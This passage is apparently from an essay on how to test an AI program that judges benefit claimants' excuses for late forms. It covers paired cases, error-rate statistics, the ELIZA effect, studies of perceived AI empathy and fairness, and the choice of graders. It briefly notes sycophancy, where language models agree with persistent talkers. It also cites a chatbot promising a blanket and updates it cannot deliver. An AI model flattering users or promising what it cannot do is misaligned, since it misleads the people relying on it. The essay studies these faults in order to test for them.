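The testers then can't count how often an officer changes her decision, but they can compare how often officers accept the hospital cases and the holiday cases. For the program, the share of pairs it gets right equals the gap between its two acceptance rates, provided it never accepts the holiday case in a pair while refusing the hospital case. Suppose officers accept 141 of the 150 hospital cases and 9 of the 150 holiday cases, and 138 and 12 when the excuses are retold.

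| Who decided | Gap in acceptance, usual words | Gap in acceptance, retold |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 92 points | 55 points |
| Officers | 88 points | 84 points |

On these figures, the program is slightly better than the officers when claimants use the expected words, and much worse when they don't. If the officers' score had also fallen to 55 points, the testers should have attributed the drop to their own retelling.

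The officers should work under ordinary conditions, with their usual time for each file. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who calls the habit of comparing machines with idealized humans "anthropofabulation".

The exam also needs cases that the program hasn't seen. Holding back some old decisions from the developers is the easiest way to get them, but as Chen and colleagues point out, success on cases from the same source as the training data doesn't necessarily carry over to cases of a different kind. So the testers would have to invent excuses that nobody in the office has met. For example, one claimant might have used an app that mistranslated "thirty days" in the letter as "thirty working days", while in the paired case the app got it right. The testers would also need new excuses for every exam, since a supplier who had seen the old ones could train the program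 on them.

Testers should also challenge refusals, as real claimants do. A tester playing the claimant might ask whether the decision would have been different if she had phoned the office during the month. If the program answers yes, the testers add the phone call to the file and run it again. If it still refuses, it was wrong about its own decision. The program should also give some weight to her explanation that she renewed the car insurance because she needed the car to reach the hospital, but not to her simply complaining three times in a row. Language models are known to tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, a fault called sycophancy, which would favor persistent claimants over shy ones.

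### No grave errors in 300 cases

Average scores say little about disasters. Suppose the testers also give the program 300 randomly chosen past cases, and find no grave error, such as stopping the rent of someone who was plainly entitled to it. If the program makes grave errors at a rate p, its chance of getting through 300 cases without one is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

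So a program that ruins one claimant in a hundred would still get a clean result about one time in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, the exam has ruled out rates above about 1%, but no lower rate. (A quick way to find this limit is to divide three by the number of cases.)

The true rate might be much lower, or even zero. But in an office that handles a million forms a year, a 1% rate would mean grave errors for 10,000 people. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the program would have to decide about 30,000 cases without a grave error. It could do that over a weekend, but somebody has to check the decisions. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's full-time work.

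Nobody asks a recruit for 30,000 flawless decisions, though she would need as many to provide the same evidence. Her mistakes are limited to her own caseload, while the program could make mistakes across all of them. A sensible office would start the program on a small share of the forms and have officers check every refusal, since wrong refusals do most of the harm. The checked cases would add to the evidence.

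### Too much credit and too little

Somebody has to grade the program's letters and conversations, and people can see too much or too little understanding in a machine. The *ELIZA effect*, named after Weizenbaum's chatbot, is the tendency to see more understanding in a program's words than is there. It can persist even in people who know how the program works.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that some people tried to expose ELIZA, but many more avoided questions they knew would confuse it. Not all of those who avoided such questions were fooled. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies digital media, thinks people who talk to such a program for long end up playing along with it, much as they do with fiction. Whether people are fooled or playing along, a program does well when nobody asks it questions that might confuse it. The testers should therefore write such questions in advance, and they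 shouldn't take a claimant's sense of being understood as evidence that the program understood her.

People also give a machine less credit when they know it is a machine. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, report nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies about their own emotional situations. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as written by a person than when they were labelled as written by AI. Participants who suspected, unprompted, that the supposed person had used AI also gave lower ratings. The label mattered most for replies that emphasized shared feeling and care for the person.

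Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, seem to have found the opposite. In four experiments, 556 people rated replies to short accounts of personal experiences. Some replies were written by GPT-4 and others by people, including trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate, even when the replies were correctly labelled as AI or human.

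The two results are compatible. Rubin and colleagues kept the author the same and changed the label, while Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared texts by different authors. Labeling a reply as AI-written can lower its rating and still leave it above the human replies. Participants in Ovsyannikova's experiments also read about someone else's troubles, so it may have mattered less to them whether the writer cared. And each set of human replies came from only five people, which is a small sample for a claim about experts.

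Compassion ratings are also a weak test for an office because they can reward offers that a machine can't carry out. In *Empathy AI in healthcare*, the reply with the highest compassion score came from Claude, which the researchers had asked to imagine working in a hospital and speaking to a patient frustrated by a long wait. Claude offered the patient a blanket, water and snacks, and promised to keep him updated personally. A kind nurse might say the same, but a chatbot can't bring anyone a blanket. A benefits program could earn high marks in the same way by promising to look into a claimant's case itself, so graders should check whether it can do what it offers.

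### A hearing before a robot judge

Kindness is only part of what people want from an official. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans whether a machine's procedure was fair. Participants read a story about John Smith, who either loses a dispute over a $2,500 camera, is refused bail, or gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. A person or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and by a process that was either easy or impossible to follow. The story described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent.

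A second experiment, with 5,086 participants, used only the bail story. On a scale from 1 to 7, having an algorithm decide lowered the fairness rating by 0.578, a hearing raised it by 0.287, and an understandable process raised it by 0.295. The two improvements together almost exactly cancel the penalty:

0.287 + 0.295 − 0.578 = 0.004.

People therefore rated an algorithm with both improvements about as fair as a human judge with neither. They rated a human judge with both fairer still.

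The researchers also estimated why the ratings were lower. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Doubts about whether the algorithm understood John's perspective accounted for only 12%, and doubts about whether he had a chance to speak for 2%. If that is right, most people's objection to robot judges isn't mainly that they lack understanding. But the breakdown rests on an assumption that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia say nobody can verify. The participants were also reading about a stranger in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Someone whose own rent was at stake might care more about being understood.

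The ratings also measure how fair a procedure looks. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. An office could presumably improve its ratings just as much with a hearing whose transcript the program ignored. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought adjudication is distinctive because people take part in it by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. By that standard, a hearing is a sham if nothing the claimant says could affect the result. The testers can check this with paired transcripts, one in which she mentions that her sister was meant to be opening the post and one in which she doesn't.

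### Experts, claimants and later events

Blind grading removes the effect of labels, but the office still has to choose the graders. Retired officers know the regulations and can recognize a grave error, but they may share the office's old prejudices and know little about life on benefits. Graders who don't know a subject can fail to tell good answers from bad ones. In Collins's second gravitational-wave test, social scientists who graded the answers without knowing the field gave everyone nearly the same score.

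People who have claimed benefits themselves would be better at judging whether the program has understood a claimant's situation, but they might also want every claimant to win. The office could therefore hide the verdict from them and ask them to grade only the program's account of how things looked to the claimant. If they say that no one in her position would think that way, the program has misunderstood her, even if it accepted her form.

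Checking decisions against later events might seem the best test of all, because the result doesn't depend on a grader's sympathies. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) describes three ways to show that a machine judge is more accurate than a human one. Everybody may agree that it is, as with the robot umpires in minor-league baseball (human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong). The machine may do better on some measure, or people may trust how it decides.

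Whether released defendants commit crimes is a rough measure of bail decisions. By one estimate that Hasday cites, an algorithm could reduce crime by 14% to 25% while jailing no more people than judges did. Decisions about late forms have no similar measure. Whether the claimant keeps her flat next year doesn't show whether she had good cause in March. Later events can settle some of the facts, as when the hospital confirms her dates, but not whether those facts excuse her.

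Hasday suggests testing machine judges on how well their decisions match those of appeal judges. This would work for late forms too, but people too ill or ashamed to open their post are also unlikely to appeal, so the office would need to send the tribunal a random sample of cases nobody appealed.

His argument from process uses a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If three officers decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right more often than any one of them:

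0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

A program that reproduced the majority's decisions would therefore beat a typical officer. But by the same theorem, if each officer is right only 40% of the time about depressed claimants, the majority is right about 35% of the time, and the majority of a larger group would do even worse. A program that copied the majority would then apply the office's prejudice more consistently than a typical officer does.

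### When competent people disagree

Some late forms have no answer that every competent officer would give, and better measurement won't produce one. The same problem arises even in baseball. Under the written rule, a pitch that just clips the strike zone is a strike, but human umpires usually call it a ball, as Hasday explains, and players expect them to. Radar can locate the ball to within a fraction of an inch, but that doesn't settle whether the written rule or the umpires' practice is right.

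Volokh suggests that a consumer group and a business group agree on a set of test cases for a machine arbitrator and on the results, or ranges of results, it should reach. The same method would suit the benefits office, where a claimants' charity and the department could agree on test cases about late forms. Testers could then mark the machine's decisions right or wrong in the cases where the two sides agreed.

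Where they didn't, paired cases would still be useful, because people who disagree about a verdict often agree about what would strengthen or weaken an excuse. The charity thinks a month at a deathbed is good cause, and the department isn't so sure. Both would say the excuse is weaker if the claimant's sister had read her the letter over the phone. The testers could run each version of the case twenty times. If the program accepted the excuse 13 times in the original case and 17 times in the altered one, both sides would have reason to worry, though with so few runs they should repeat the test before drawing conclusions.

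The exam should include the disputed cases, because they take the most judgment and the exam would be too easy without them. The office should also check whether the program favors one outcome in these cases. If officers split evenly on them and the program refuses 80%, installing it would change the policy on good cause without anyone voting for the change.

### Four conclusions people might draw

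Suppose a program passes all these tests, including the retold excuses, the unfamiliar ones and the awkward questions. People might conclude that it does the work, that it understands claimants, that it may hold the office, or that it has a mind that others owe something to.

Passing the exam would show that the program does the work, within limits. The exam covers one version of the program, with access to certain files, on the kinds of late form the testers thought of. Volokh compares appointing such a program to promoting an associate at a law firm, but the associate is still the same person after the promotion. A supplier can replace a program overnight, so the office would have to repeat the exam for each new version.

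Whether the program understands depends on what understanding is. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing about whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr A looks at its performance, Dr M at its internal representations, Dr E at its history, and Dr P at whether it has ever felt anxious. Dr A would take a pass as strong evidence that the program understands excuses for late forms, since it had to deal with new ones. Dr M would call the pass good but indirect evidence, and would want to see someone intervene on the program's internal workings. Dr E might ask whether it had learned about claimants from claimants or only from officials' files. The pass wouldn't change Dr P's mind. The office doesn't need to settle their dispute to report that the program distinguishes good excuses from bad ones, including unfamiliar ones, which all four could accept. The exam doesn't support the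 much bigger claim that the program understands grief.

Passing wouldn't show that the program may hold the office. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, according to Chen and colleagues, but passing the bar exam doesn't make anyone a judge. Somebody with the authority has to make the appointment, somebody has to answer for the decisions, and claimants need a way to appeal. People who insist on role-reversibility would also have as much reason to object as before. A failure is more decisive than a pass. If a program falls to 55% when claimants use their own words, it shouldn't be deciding what counts as good cause, even if the law allows it.

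Passing the exam is almost no evidence that the program has a mind with moral claims. The exam tested decisions about forms, not whether anything matters to the program or whether it can suffer. A dog would fail it, but kicking the dog would still be wrong. The graders' reactions are also least trustworthy on this question, because people can come to believe that a writer has feelings after reading a moving letter about a dying father, or that it has none after seeing the label "AI". If convincing evidence of feeling came from somewhere else, the office would have to consider whether it was right to make the program read about dying people all day.
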